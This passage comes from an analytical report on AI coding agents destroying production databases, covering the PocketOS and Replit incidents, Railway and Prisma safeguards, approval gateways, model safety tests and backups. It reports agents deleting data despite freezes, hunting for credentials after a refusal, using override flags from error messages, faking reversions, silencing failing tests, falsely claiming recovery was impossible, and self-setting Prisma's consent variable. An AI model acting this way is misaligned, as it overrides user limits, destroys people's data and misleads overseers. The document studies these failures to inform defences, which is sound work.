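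Requests for extra permission also wear people down. Jarmak notes that a stream of nearly identical requests teaches reviewers to approve by reflex, and suggests asking for approval once per meaningful decision. A reviewer might approve a whole plan for deploying one version of one service, but each deletion or credential change would need its own approval. Some engineers doubt that anyone can set permissions task by task once many agents share a system.

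Least privilege also protects little unless it covers nearly every token. If nine of the ten tokens on a developer's laptop have narrow permissions, an agent that searches the laptop can still use the tenth, as the agent at PocketOS did with a forgotten token.

The claim that the model doesn't set the blast radius holds up well against all this, but it covers only the worst case. How often an agent gets near the worst case depends on the model. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, safety varied with the combination of model and harness, even though every combination faced the same hazards. Two companies with identical permissions could therefore have very different losses.

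Permissions also can't help much when the task is to delete something. The Railway customer who lost a volume on April 13 had found two volumes attached at the same location, which stopped the database from starting. Removing one was a reasonable fix, but the customer removed the wrong one. Any token that allowed the fix would also have allowed the mistake, unless someone had already worked out which volume was safe to delete and limited the token to it. Jarmak describes a practitioner who asked, after the PocketOS deletion, how to separate destructive requests from legitimate ones when both go through the same interface. The practitioner found no satisfactory answer in permissions, short of having a person approve every call.

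## The case that platforms make deletion too easy

On April 13, a Railway customer removed the wrong volume. People who blame the platform argue that the customer could have recovered the data if Railway had waited two days before erasing it, regardless of the token's permissions.

On this view, engineers built these tools for careful people who know what they are about to delete and hesitate first. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) wrote that the resulting losses "aren't really agent failures. They're tool failures." Madden, who works for the database software company Prisma, argues that database tools have for decades relied on users to know what they are doing.

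Tools made for agents often lack safeguards too. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined tools that agents reach through MCP, and counted a tool as destructive if it could, for example, irreversibly delete data, send messages or move money. An estimated 90% of the destructive tools had no confirmation step on the server (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%). About 70% had neither a confirmation step nor a label marking them as destructive, and another 20% had only the label. The agent's harness may still ask a person first, but that depends on how each customer has set it up.

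### The same deletion, with and without an undo

Until August 2025, deleting a volume on Railway was final. Railway then introduced a 48-hour grace period for volumes deleted in the dashboard, the website where customers manage their projects (*Changelog #0252*, 2025). Railway queues the deletion and emails the customer a link for undoing it, and the customer can restore the volume with one click during that period. On April 3, 2026, Railway extended the same grace period to the command that deletes a whole project (*Changelog #0284*, 2026).

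The API request that deletes a volume still took effect immediately. Railway knew that the API bypassed the dashboard's safeguard, because the employee who answered antjanlaban said so.

Agents tend to use the API because it requires only a token and a line of text, whereas using the dashboard would require them to control a browser and log in as the customer. It is reasonable for a platform to run every authenticated request immediately when the requests come from a deployment script, because an engineer has usually thought about the deletion in advance and tried the script on something unimportant. But an agent may write the request seconds before sending it.

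Other cloud providers have rules like Railway's old one. Akamai's *Delete a volume* describes deleting a volume as an action that cannot be undone. Some companies have added safeguards. Snowflake's *Snowpark Container Services job service* describes a change that makes the service take a snapshot before it deletes a volume.

Railway changed its API within days of the PocketOS deletion. In *Changelog #0288* (2026), Railway wrote that "one curl shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database" (curl is a common command for sending a request). Railway now delays API deletions by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions made in the dashboard, and it also delays deleting the volume's backups. PocketOS noticed its loss within minutes, so the delay would have given it ample time, but a company that lost a volume on Friday evening and noticed on Monday morning would be too late.

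The grace period also covers only deleted volumes. In May 2026, muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, asked Railway to recover a volume replaced by mistake. The reply was that a deleted volume would be recoverable for 48 hours, but that there was "no path forward" if the customer had wiped it instead. Two weeks later, yura250292 (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, reported that a mistaken command had removed every table from a live database. The volume still existed, so there was no volume deletion to undo. Railway declined to restore the data, saying that it doesn't do so after a user's own action.

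Undoing a deletion is also not always easy. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026) describes how a customer reattached a deleted volume but could not read its files. The volume, which held only development data, remained scheduled for deletion.

### Error messages that include the override

Many command-line tools, like Terraform, ask for confirmation before destroying data but have an option to skip this step. If nobody is there to answer, the tool may exit with an error that mentions the option. One message that Madden reproduces reads "Use the --accept-data-loss flag to ignore the data loss warnings". A developer might then check what is about to be lost, but an agent trying to make the command succeed can add the flag and run it again.

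Madden attributes one large loss to this pattern. Someone asked an agent to change one field in a database's schema, the description of its tables and fields. The settings file pointed to the production database, and the tool didn't check for this. The agent followed the error text to get past the warning, and the database lost 87 tables. Madden links to a bug report filed against Claude Code but doesn't say which tool or flag the agent used, or whether the owner recovered the data.

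Prisma's tool made destructive commands easy to reach. When older versions could not apply a change cleanly, they offered to reset the database, which deletes all its data and rebuilds the tables. The prompt warned that all data would be lost and defaulted to "no". Version 6.5, released in March 2025, removed the prompt, which Prisma's release notes called "a mistake". It printed an error instead, but the error message listed the reset command as a workaround (Prisma, 2025).

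In version 6.15, released in August 2025, Prisma began detecting popular coding agents and blocking their forced database resets until the user explicitly confirmed them (Prisma, 2025). Agents could still destroy data by running `db push`, which changes a database to match the schema, with the flag that accepts data loss. Prisma extended the check to that command eleven months later, in version 7.9. The same release removed the reset tool from Prisma's MCP server, which had made it directly available to agents.

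Version 8 of Prisma, which Madden presented in July 2026, has no reset command. A developer edits a file called the contract, which lists the tables and fields the application needs, and Prisma works out how to change the database to match. To empty the database through Prisma, an agent would first have to remove the tables from the contract, and a reviewer could see that edit.

According to Prisma's *db update*, the `db update` command asks a separate question about each table or field whose data the change would lose. If nobody is there to answer, the command fails, and its error still lists the flags that would let the change proceed. But each flag now identifies what it deletes, as in `--delete Legacy` for a table called Legacy, and the command fails if a flag doesn't match any of the questions. An agent trying to change one field would probably have to list dozens of unrelated tables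 before it could destroy them. In PostgreSQL, a common type of database, however, one flag can remove a whole named group of tables.

Prisma advises against using `db update` on production, where developers are supposed to apply migrations (files of planned changes) instead. In version 8, each database carries a marker recording which version of the contract it matches, and a migration runs only on a database at the version it was written for. Madden lists a wrong connection string among the mistakes this prevents. But the check would stop a migration meant for staging from running on production only if the two were at different versions, and they may well match just before a change.

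Version 8 also removes the shadow database, a spare database that earlier versions used to work out what a migration should contain. Prisma wiped the shadow database at the start of every run without asking, so anyone who supplied the production database's address by mistake lost all the data in production. This happened to yura250292 with `prisma migrate diff`, a command whose name suggests that it only compares two things.

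According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), an agent using Claude Opus 5 made the same mistake on July 28, 2026, and dropped all 22 tables of a developer's live database, though the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. People make this mistake too, so it is hard to blame the agent's judgement alone. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi described typing the production address into the command and losing every table.

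### Approvals that don't fix the target

A person's approval protects less than it seems to if the system doesn't check that the action it runs is the one the person approved. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has approval to drain a test node, which means taking one test machine out of service. If the system checks only that the agent has a valid permission, the agent can use that permission on a production database machine instead. This could happen because an attacker planted instructions in a log file or because the agent mixed up two identifiers.

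KedgeFlow is a design for preventing this, with a working prototype. A change goes through these steps:

1. The agent submits a proposal that fixes the action, its target and its settings, including the version of the target it expects to find.
2. A separate controller checks the proposal against the company's policy and any evidence the policy requires, such as a human review. If the proposal passes, the controller signs a permission for that exact request.
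3. The agent presents the permission to a gateway, which holds the credentials for the target. The agent has none. The gateway refuses the request if anything in it differs from what the controller signed.
4. The gateway marks the permission as used in a shared record. It checks and updates the record in one indivisible step, so two simultaneous requests can't both use the same permission.
5. The gateway checks that the permission is still valid under current policy and sends the request. The target applies the change only if it is still at the expected version.

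Sometimes the gateway sends a request and gets no reply, so it can't tell whether the change went through. The permission then stays used, because a second attempt might repeat the change. He and Yu prove that at most one request can use each permission, provided that all gateways share the record and nobody restores an older copy of it. This is because a gateway can claim only an unused permission, claiming it makes it used, and nothing makes it unused again.

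The prototype passed all 58 tests. In one set, either 32 or 128 clients tried to use each of 82 permissions at the same time. Of the 6,560 attempts, exactly one succeeded for each permission. In another test, 32 identical requests reached the gateway at once and produced a single change. The gateway also refused requests whose target or settings differed from those the permission covered, without using up the permission.

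These results show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how it would perform in a company. A script stood in for the misled agent, the target was simulated, and everything ran on one computer. In one test with a deliberately lax policy, the controller approved a harmful change and the gateway carried it out exactly as approved.

Facts can also change between approval and execution. An engineer might approve the deletion of an unused disk at noon, and a colleague might attach it to a live service before the agent deletes it at two. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and Gupta (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, built a system that cancels an approval when the facts behind it change. They replayed 42 scripted cases, including 15 where later events had invalidated the approval. The system stopped 14 of those 15 actions before they ran and compensated for the effects of the other one afterwards.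 The test was an easy one because they compared the system with one that never rechecks approvals.

### What each safeguard stops

Platforms can combine these approvals with soft delete, deletion protection and staged changes. Deletion protection is a setting that makes the service refuse to delete a disk or database until someone turns the setting off. With staged changes, a service collects the requested changes and applies none of them until someone has reviewed the list. For example, when a customer removes a database in Railway's dashboard, the removal goes into a list of pending changes, and the customer can cancel the removal before it takes effect.

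| Safeguard | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Soft delete | Permanent loss from a deletion that someone notices in time | Damage inside a disk that still exists, or a deletion noticed too late |
| Deletion protection | A deletion sent to the wrong resource | A caller who can turn the setting off |
| Staged changes | An unwanted change that a reviewer spots | A request sent by a route that skips the review |
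| Approval tied to exact parameters | A switched target or a repeated request | A harmful request that someone approved |

Of the four, only soft delete helps after a deletion. The other three prevent deletions, and each would have helped in different incidents. For example, an agent running Terraform commands deleted DataTalks.Club's production systems and backups, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026). Deletion protection on the database would probably have made the cloud service refuse to delete it.

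A platform has to prepare an undo before a deletion, because the deletion destroys the information needed to reverse it. *CoAgent* (2026) proposes writing every tool in three parts. For a command that drops a database, the first part saves the database's structure and contents, the second runs the command, and the third can restore the database. The system holds actions that can't be reversed, such as a payment or an email to an outsider, until other agents finish any conflicting work.

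Asking for approval only when an action is hard to undo would also reduce the number of prompts people see. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how fully someone could recover from them. By default, its software asks before actions in the three classes that are hardest to undo and leaves the other two to the harness's ordinary rules. The software doesn't make backups itself, so its classification is only as reliable as the recovery arrangements behind it.

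### Whether agents can get past the safeguards

A confirmation step is weak if the agent can complete it itself, as it can with Prisma's check for agents. According to Prisma's *reset*, the agent is supposed to explain the danger, find out whether the database is in production and ask the user for consent. It then sets an environment variable to record that consent and runs the command again. But an agent can set the variable without asking the user, and the variable's name is in the public documentation. The check also works only if Prisma recognises the agent, and version 7.9 added about a dozen agents to its list.

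Confirmation works better if it requires something the agent doesn't have. Railway's command for deleting a volume has a `--yes` option, which any agent can add, but it also has an option for a two-factor code. The code usually comes from a person's phone, so an agent with only a token can't supply it. Railway's command for deleting individual files on a volume is stricter and won't run if an agent starts it.

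Deletion protection has a similar weakness. If the agent's credential can turn the setting off, the agent can still delete the resource, with two requests instead of one. The refusal might alert an agent that has confused production with staging, but an agent that treats it as another obstacle will get past it in seconds. The PocketOS agent had already responded to one obstacle by looking for another token. To stop an agent like that, the company has to reserve the power to turn off protection for a different credential, which is what people who blame permissions recommend.

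The same applies to a soft delete that the agent can cut short. Customers sometimes want to cut it short themselves, because a deleted volume still takes up space. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway user complains that a volume awaiting deletion had used up their allowance, so they could not reinstall the service it belonged to, and asks for a way to force the deletion. If Railway offered one through the API, an agent could use it too.

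Vendors tend to add protection one route at a time, often after someone has lost data. Railway protected deletions in the dashboard eight months before it protected them in the API, and wiping a volume was still irreversible in May 2026. Prisma blocked forced resets long before it blocked the flag that accepts data loss. An agent trying several ways to finish a task is quite likely to find an unprotected route. KedgeFlow's gateway also has to cover every route, and He and Yu warn that an agent could bypass it with direct API access or an inherited token.

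The companies making this case also benefit from it. In a post about the PocketOS deletion, Abdelwahab promotes Railway's agent and MCP server and asserts that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, since an agent can misuse a permitted tool. KedgeFlow is published by OpenKedge.io, where He and Yu work, and Bhadane and colleagues have a similar connection to the kind of system they tested. These commercial interests are a reason to look for independent tests, especially of claims that a product makes a whole class of mistakes impossible. They don't make the remedies wrong, and Railway's 48-hour delay is easy to justify on its own merits.

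Madden acknowledges that no database tool can stop an agent that has the production password, because the agent can connect directly and run any command. Prisma plans to address this with a service that backs up the database and then runs migrations for customers, so that neither the developer nor the agent needs permission to change the production database. The service will work only for databases hosted with Prisma.

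## The case that the agent's judgement is to blame

People who blame the agent's judgement argue that a competent person with the PocketOS agent's access would have stopped and asked. Many engineers know the production password, and most never delete the database. In the PocketOS case, the task was in staging, the token came from an unrelated file, and nobody had mentioned deleting a disk. A new employee who noticed any one of these would probably have messaged a colleague before going further.

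OpenAI takes a similar view of its own models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on a new model's risks and the company's tests of it, describes the model's alignment as the main way to prevent harm when many people use an agent, and adds, "There is no substitute for this." Alignment here means how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend. OpenAI traces most misbehaviour in coding work to overeagerness and to "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited".

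Good judgement would also prevent some mistakes that permissions can't. A narrower token would not have stopped the Railway customer from removing the wrong volume, but an agent that checked which volume the database was using would have removed the right one.

Asking is cheap compared with a large mistake. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour takes five minutes to answer an agent's question, the answer costs about $8. In the earlier example of the dental software company, the production database is worth $2 million, and if the agent can't reach the backups, there is a 2% chance that nobody can restore it after a deletion. Deleting it by mistake therefore costs $40,000 on average, so an agent about to delete a disk should ask unless it is more than 99.98% sure that the disk doesn't hold that database. But users already accept nearly all approval prompts, and an agent that asked about everything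 would make that habit worse, so it has to judge which questions are worth asking.

The PocketOS agent deleted a disk when its task didn't call for any deletion. Competent people also delete the wrong thing. The Amazon employee who caused the 2017 outage mistyped a command, and the Railway customer picked the wrong volume, but both had good reason to be removing something.

An agent may also know less than an employee would. It might see a disk only as a string of letters and digits, while an employee would remember that the disk holds the bookings. Some apparent lapses of judgement are gaps in information, although an agent can still ask for what it doesn't know.

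### The Replit incident

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent deleted a live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. Replit is a platform where people build software by describing what they want. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was trying out the platform and posting about it on social media. Fortune's *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (2025) draws on those posts.

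A "code and action freeze" was supposed to prevent any change to the live system, but the agent ran commands anyway and wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty and had violated instructions to wait for a person's approval.

The Daily WTF's caution about the PocketOS "confession" also applies to this explanation, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. He wrote that this "should never be possible".

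The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data manually. He suspected that the agent had either made up the answer or not known the recovery options, and told Fortune that he would challenge such a statement next time.

A less persistent owner might have lost the data for good. Someone who believes that recovery is impossible may start from scratch, or let a grace period like Railway's run out while the provider still has a copy. Poor judgement can therefore raise u in the loss formula, the chance that nobody restores the data, as well as m, the number of mistakes.

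Masad announced that Replit had begun to separate development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change the code. None of these changes requires the agent to follow instructions better. Separate databases keep live data out of its reach, and the planning mode would stop it from changing code during a freeze. A careful person would have obeyed the freeze, so the incident is good evidence that the agent's judgement was at fault, but it is weaker evidence that better judgement is the remedy, since Replit chose remedies that don't depend on it.

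### What users complain about

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) looked for more failures of this kind in GitHub issues, where users of a tool can post bug reports and complaints. Their study, part of the ASE 2026 software engineering conference in October, covers harm during ordinary work and excludes deliberate attacks.

They collected 16,586 issues from 13 repositories, including Anthropic's Claude Code repository. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, leaving 789. Three people read those and discarded setup errors, feature requests and ordinary bugs, which left 547 confirmed failures. The table gives some of the most common kinds, along with the number of failures that led to data loss. One report can count in several rows.

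| What the report described | Reports | Share of the 547 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| The agent destroyed data, code or system files without authorization | 134 | 24.5% |
| The agent got around an access control | 100 | 18.3% |
| The agent said it had done something without evidence that it had | 86 | 15.7% |
| The user lost data as a result | 170 | 31.1% |

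Violations of instructions top the list, as people who blame the agent's judgement would expect. In one case, a developer told an agent to add code to a live system without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a settings file, and the system wouldn't start. The agent then reported that it had reversed the change, but the change was still there.

Al Hasan and Biswas rated each failure on a five-point scale:

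- Level 1 (negligible) covers trivial matters of style.
- Level 2 (low) covers changes that make code harder to maintain.
- Level 3 (medium) covers silent damage, such as disabling security checks so that a failing test passes.
- Level 4 (high) covers severe harm that someone can repair with a lot of manual work.
- Level 5 (critical) covers immediate harm that nobody can reverse.

They rated 176 of the 547 failures high (level 4) and 150 critical (level 5), for a total of 326, or nearly 60%. The word "critical" overstates some of these cases, which were far less serious than a company losing all its customers' records. In one, an agent set up an expensive database for 35 megabytes of data, and a developer discovered the $2,400 cloud bill six months later. In another, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code, which the user said had compromised 23 days of work.

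Fixing bugs and setting up or configuring software accounted for more than 65% of the failures. Both require an agent to change files and run commands, so it has more chances to break something than when it only writes documentation. About two thirds of the failures in each category were of high or critical severity.

The most common contributing factor in the study, found in 244 reports, was that the agent put its main task ahead of a restriction on how to do it. In 141 reports, the agent treated something sensitive as if it were ordinary. One agent was asked to debug a request that kept failing authorization. It searched the developer's machine for credentials and sent them in a request that left them in an outside service's logs.

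In another 136 reports, the agent acted on false beliefs about the system. One agent relied on eight-day-old notes, concluded that a working login system was broken and proposed deleting the code. In 122 reports, the agent got rid of an error message or a failing test without fixing the underlying problem.

Most of these are failures of judgement in the everyday sense, but the researchers had to infer them from users' descriptions because public reports rarely include a full log. They examined 15 reports more closely and attributed nine failures to the model and six to the software around it. The sample is too small to settle the proportions, but it suggests that a better model would fix only some of these failures.

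### Why complaints can't give a failure rate

A failure rate can't be calculated from complaints alone, because they don't include the tasks that went well. The 547 failures would mean a rate of about 1 in 1,800 if agents attempted one million tasks, or about 1 in 180,000 if they attempted 100 million. Unreported failures would raise either rate.

The complaints are also a skewed sample. People are more likely to report a deleted database than an untidy file, so severe failures are probably a smaller share of all failures than of complaints. Irreversible harm was uncommon in the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed. On the other hand, companies often deal with their worst failures privately. A tool can also attract more complaints than a less safe one because more people use it, so the many reports about Claude Code don't show that it is unusually dangerous.

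Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that their data can't show how likely each kind of task is to fail, yet they write that the risk of catastrophic failure "scales directly with environmental autonomy". The share of complaints about bug fixing and setup doesn't support this. If those tasks made up 65% of what people asked agents to do and were no riskier than other work, they would still produce 65% of the complaints.

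Severity within each category is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how common the task is. About two thirds of the complaints about bug fixing and setup were of high or critical severity, compared with less than half of those about documentation and optimization. This comparison is fair only if people are equally willing to report minor failures in both groups.

### How developers test for destructive actions

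Developers can measure how often a model takes destructive actions in their own tests, since they choose the tasks and count every result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) includes one such test. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered the user's edits. A model asked simply to "clean the folder" could then delete someone's unsaved work.

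OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarded the agent for leaving those edits alone. It then built a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 in the results reproduced by OwnYourAI, up from 0.76 for the previous model. The test closely resembles the training, so the score may not predict how the model behaves in less familiar situations.

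Five months later, users reported serious losses with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) collects several of their reports. Matt Shumer, the chief executive of OthersideAI, said Sol had wiped nearly every file on a Mac during a clean-up. The developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database after Sol ran "destructive integration tests" nobody had requested.

In every reported case, the agent had full access to the machine and ran outside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks its commands can reach. nocode.tech quotes Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of Codex, acknowledging this. The cases can support blaming either the agent's permissions or its judgement, because a sandbox would have contained the tests and a careful engineer would not have run them.

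According to 0dev's *OpenAI mitigates Codex file deletion issue caused by GPT-5.6 models*, OpenAI responded with new instructions for the agent, stronger automated checks on risky deletion commands and more safety training.

In September 2026, OpenAI compared Sol with GPT-6 Astra on several tests. To look for destructive actions, it gave each model tasks in realistic workplace applications, such as email, project management and sales software. The testers designed the tasks to make mistakes easy, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. They ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which is instructions that tell the model when it must stop and get the user's approval.

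Two other tests begin just after something has blocked the model, either an obstacle in the environment, such as an "access denied" error, or a second AI model that refused to let a command run. The tested model fails if it looks for a way around the obstacle or, after a refusal, tries much the same command again. The PocketOS agent was in a similar position after its credential mismatch.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, then had each model produce a new final turn while another AI system simulated the results of the model's commands. A monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

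### Whether the scores are improving

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving a user's edits (higher is better) | 0.66 (GPT-5-Codex) | 0.88 (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| Destructive actions at work, without the confirmation policy | 2.9% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.0% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Destructive actions at work, with the confirmation policy | 0.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.0% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Trying to get around an obstacle in the environment | 64% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 19% (GPT-6 Astra) |
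| Retrying or bypassing a refused command | 5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Replayed tasks flagged at level 3 or above | 0.135% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.063% (GPT-6 Astra) |

Astra did better than Sol wherever there was room to improve. OpenAI built both obstacle tests after it finished training Astra, so Astra can't have learned those particular tests. The drop in flagged tasks, from 73 to 34, is also too large to be due to chance.

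The confirmation policy reduced Sol's destructive actions to 0.0%, the score that Astra achieved without it. This supports the view that judgement is to blame, because it shows that instructions to stop and ask can work. But the test used office applications, and the result may not hold for coding agents with full access to a machine, which caused the losses that users reported in July.

A model that scored 0.0% may still make destructive mistakes occasionally. If a model made one in 0.3% of tasks, it would have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without any. Astra disrupted a service in 0.3% of runs with the confirmation policy and in none without it. The policy is unlikely to have made the model more careless, so the difference is probably due to chance, which could also explain some of the 0.0% scores.

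Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its scores will overstate how well it normally behaves. OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model's reasoning showed this awareness, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check can't catch suspicion that a model doesn't express in its reasoning.

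Astra did worse than Sol in one category, with the monitor flagging Astra more often for searching for credentials, which the PocketOS agent had also done. In one replayed task, a user asked Astra to add fake users to a staging workspace. Astra was denied access through the normal route, so it used an administrator's connection to write the fake users directly into the database.

The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation, and OpenAI includes the findings in its card. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead without the user's answer, after receiving only automated messages (27%).

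Anthropic's models have apparently improved too. *Overview*, a wiki about the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), reports destructive actions at a rate of 0.8%, down from 25% two generations earlier. AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports 0.3% for attempts at destructive behaviour in production, so the card probably contains more than one measure. These percentages can't be compared with OpenAI's because the two companies use different tests.

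Newer models aren't always more careful than another company's older ones. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* judged Sol to be much worse in this area than Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. A company that switches to a newer, more capable model may therefore get one that makes more destructive mistakes.

### Error rates and the worst case

People who blame permissions reply that a lower error rate doesn't shrink the worst case. OpenAI's *Codex system card*, about an earlier coding model, notes that an agent with network access could accidentally destroy data in a remote database. OpenAI gave that model no network access while it worked, so it could not have caused such a loss, however bad its judgement.

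In the dental software example, an agent with the account token can destroy data worth $3,005,000, whether it makes two destructive mistakes a year or one in a century. A company that could not survive that loss might reasonably refuse to accept any risk of it.

People who blame the agent's judgement answer that expected loss depends on both the number of mistakes and the damage each one does. Cutting mistakes from two a year to one every five years would lower the company's expected loss from $111,000 a year to $11,100. The account token also reaches the backups, which raises the chance that nobody can restore a deleted production database from 2% to 50%. Each mistake has a 5% chance of hitting that database, so the yearly chance of losing it permanently would fall from 5% (2 × 5% × 50%) to 0.5%. For most companies that is a large benefit, even though the worst case stays the same.

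But the number of mistakes also depends on how much the agent does. It equals the number of potentially destructive actions multiplied by the share that are mistaken. The table below still assumes the account token, and assumes that the company's first agent takes 1,000 potentially destructive actions a year.

| | Actions a year that could destroy something | Share mistaken | Mistakes a year | Expected loss a year |
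|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1,000 | 0.2% | 2 | $111,000 |
| Better model, same workload | 1,000 | 0.02% | 0.2 | $11,100 |
| Better model, ten times the workload | 10,000 | 0.02% | 2 | $111,000 |

A tenfold rise in workload would cancel a tenfold fall in errors. That rise is plausible because a company that uses one agent for an hour a day could easily run it for ten hours, or run ten agents, and is more likely to do so once the model seems reliable. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, serious flags fell by slightly more than half, so a little over twice as much work would bring them back to the old number. At Astra's rate of about 1 in 1,600, a company that ran 10,000 similar tasks a day would get about six serious flags daily.

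Companies may also give a more reliable agent wider access. With a token for the appointments project only, the older model's expected loss was $5,000 a year. If the company gives the account token to the new model, which makes a tenth as many mistakes, the expected loss rises to $11,100, even if the new model does no more work than the old one. To keep the expected loss at $5,000, the new model would have to make about 1/22 as many mistakes as the old one.

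## The case for independent backups over prevention

A model that makes a tenth as many mistakes will still make one eventually. People who put recovery first plan for that mistake without trying to predict it. They want a good copy of the data somewhere the agent can't reach.

The case for putting recovery ahead of prevention predates AI agents. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, accidentally wiped a live database. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains why the company then chose to work mainly on recovery instead of blocking dangerous commands. Replacing the delete command with a safer version would guard against one person's mistake, but not against disk corruption or the many other ways to lose data.

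### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community whose free courses on data and machine learning have attracted more than 100,000 people. On February 26, 2026, a coding agent deleted the course platform, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* and gave more details in Rootly's interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

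He was using Claude Code to move a second project to AWS. He already managed the course platform with Terraform and wanted the new website to share its private network. Claude advised him to keep the two projects separate. He overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The rest took about an hour:

1. At around 10 p.m., the agent ran Terraform on Grigorev's new laptop. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the platform and planned to create about a hundred resources. He had expected five or six. The agent was running in a mode that skips permission prompts, and it had created some of them before he stopped it.
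2. He told the agent to delete only these duplicates and leave production alone. It began removing them through AWS's command-line tool.
3. Meanwhile, he copied his Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it, so that it could compare the new resources with the old ones. The agent unpacked the folder, and the old state file replaced the current one. Grigorev didn't notice.
4. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, on the grounds that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. He let it go ahead. Because the state file now listed the course platform, Terraform destroyed the database, the network and the servers.

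Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, said he would never have unpacked a production state file and then run `destroy` by hand. He blames himself rather than the agent, because he delegated those steps.

He wasn't worried at first, because AWS backed up the database at 2 a.m. every night. The event log showed that morning's backup, but the backup itself was gone. Around midnight he upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and support replied in about 40 minutes. They confirmed that the request had deleted the database and all its snapshots, but they had found a snapshot on AWS's side that he couldn't see.

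AWS took about 24 hours to make that snapshot available in his account. While he waited, he was working out how to rescue the course then in progress. He then rebuilt the database from the snapshot and found 1,943,200 rows in the table of students' answers. He wrote that without the snapshot, the loss would have been permanent for older courses.

Grigorev came away believing that deleting a managed database on AWS also deletes its backups. That is only partly right. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, snapshots that a customer takes manually survive. Automated backups in the same region disappear unless the customer chooses to keep them, an option that dates from November 2018, when the company announced it in AWS's *Amazon RDS Automated Backups Can Now Be Retained After Database Deletion* (2018). (RDS is the database service Grigorev used.)

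AWS warns in its documentation that customers can't recover automated backups they didn't keep. It also tells anyone who deletes a database by mistake to contact support immediately, because recovery "might be possible for up to six days". Grigorev got his data back this way, and PocketOS recovered from copies that Railway held, but neither could have counted on being able to do so.

### How much a backup leaves at risk

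The backup was made at 2 a.m. and the deletion came at about 11 p.m., so up to 21 hours of students' work was at risk. Grigorev doesn't say whether any of it was missing after the restore.

The table had gained 1,943,200 rows in about two and a half years, or roughly 2,100 a day. At that rate, 21 hours would account for about 1,900 rows, or 0.1% of the total. The true figure could be much higher because one course was in its final modules. A student whose only submission fell in those 21 hours would lose everything they had submitted.

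The interval between backups determines how much data a deletion can permanently destroy. With one backup a day, a deletion at a random moment loses 12 hours of data on average and 24 at worst. Hourly backups cut that to 30 minutes and one hour. Engineers decide the most data they are willing to lose, called the recovery point objective, and choose a backup interval that meets it.

RDS can do much better than 21 hours. Its automated backups include transaction logs of every change to the database. As AWS's *Backup and recovery for Amazon RDS* explains, the service saves these logs every five minutes and can replay them on top of the daily backup, so a customer can usually restore the database to any moment up to about five minutes ago. Grigorev's deletion removed the logs along with the rest of the automated backups. If he had kept those backups when the database was deleted, he could have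 restored it himself and lost only a few minutes of work.

The most recent copy is often stored closest to the original, so it is also the easiest to lose along with it. Grigorev now also exports the database every night to S3, AWS's file storage. That copy would survive another `terraform destroy`, but it can be a day old. A company that can't tolerate losing a day of data needs the logs to recover from ordinary faults and an independent copy, updated more than once a day, to recover from the worst ones.

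### What makes a backup independent

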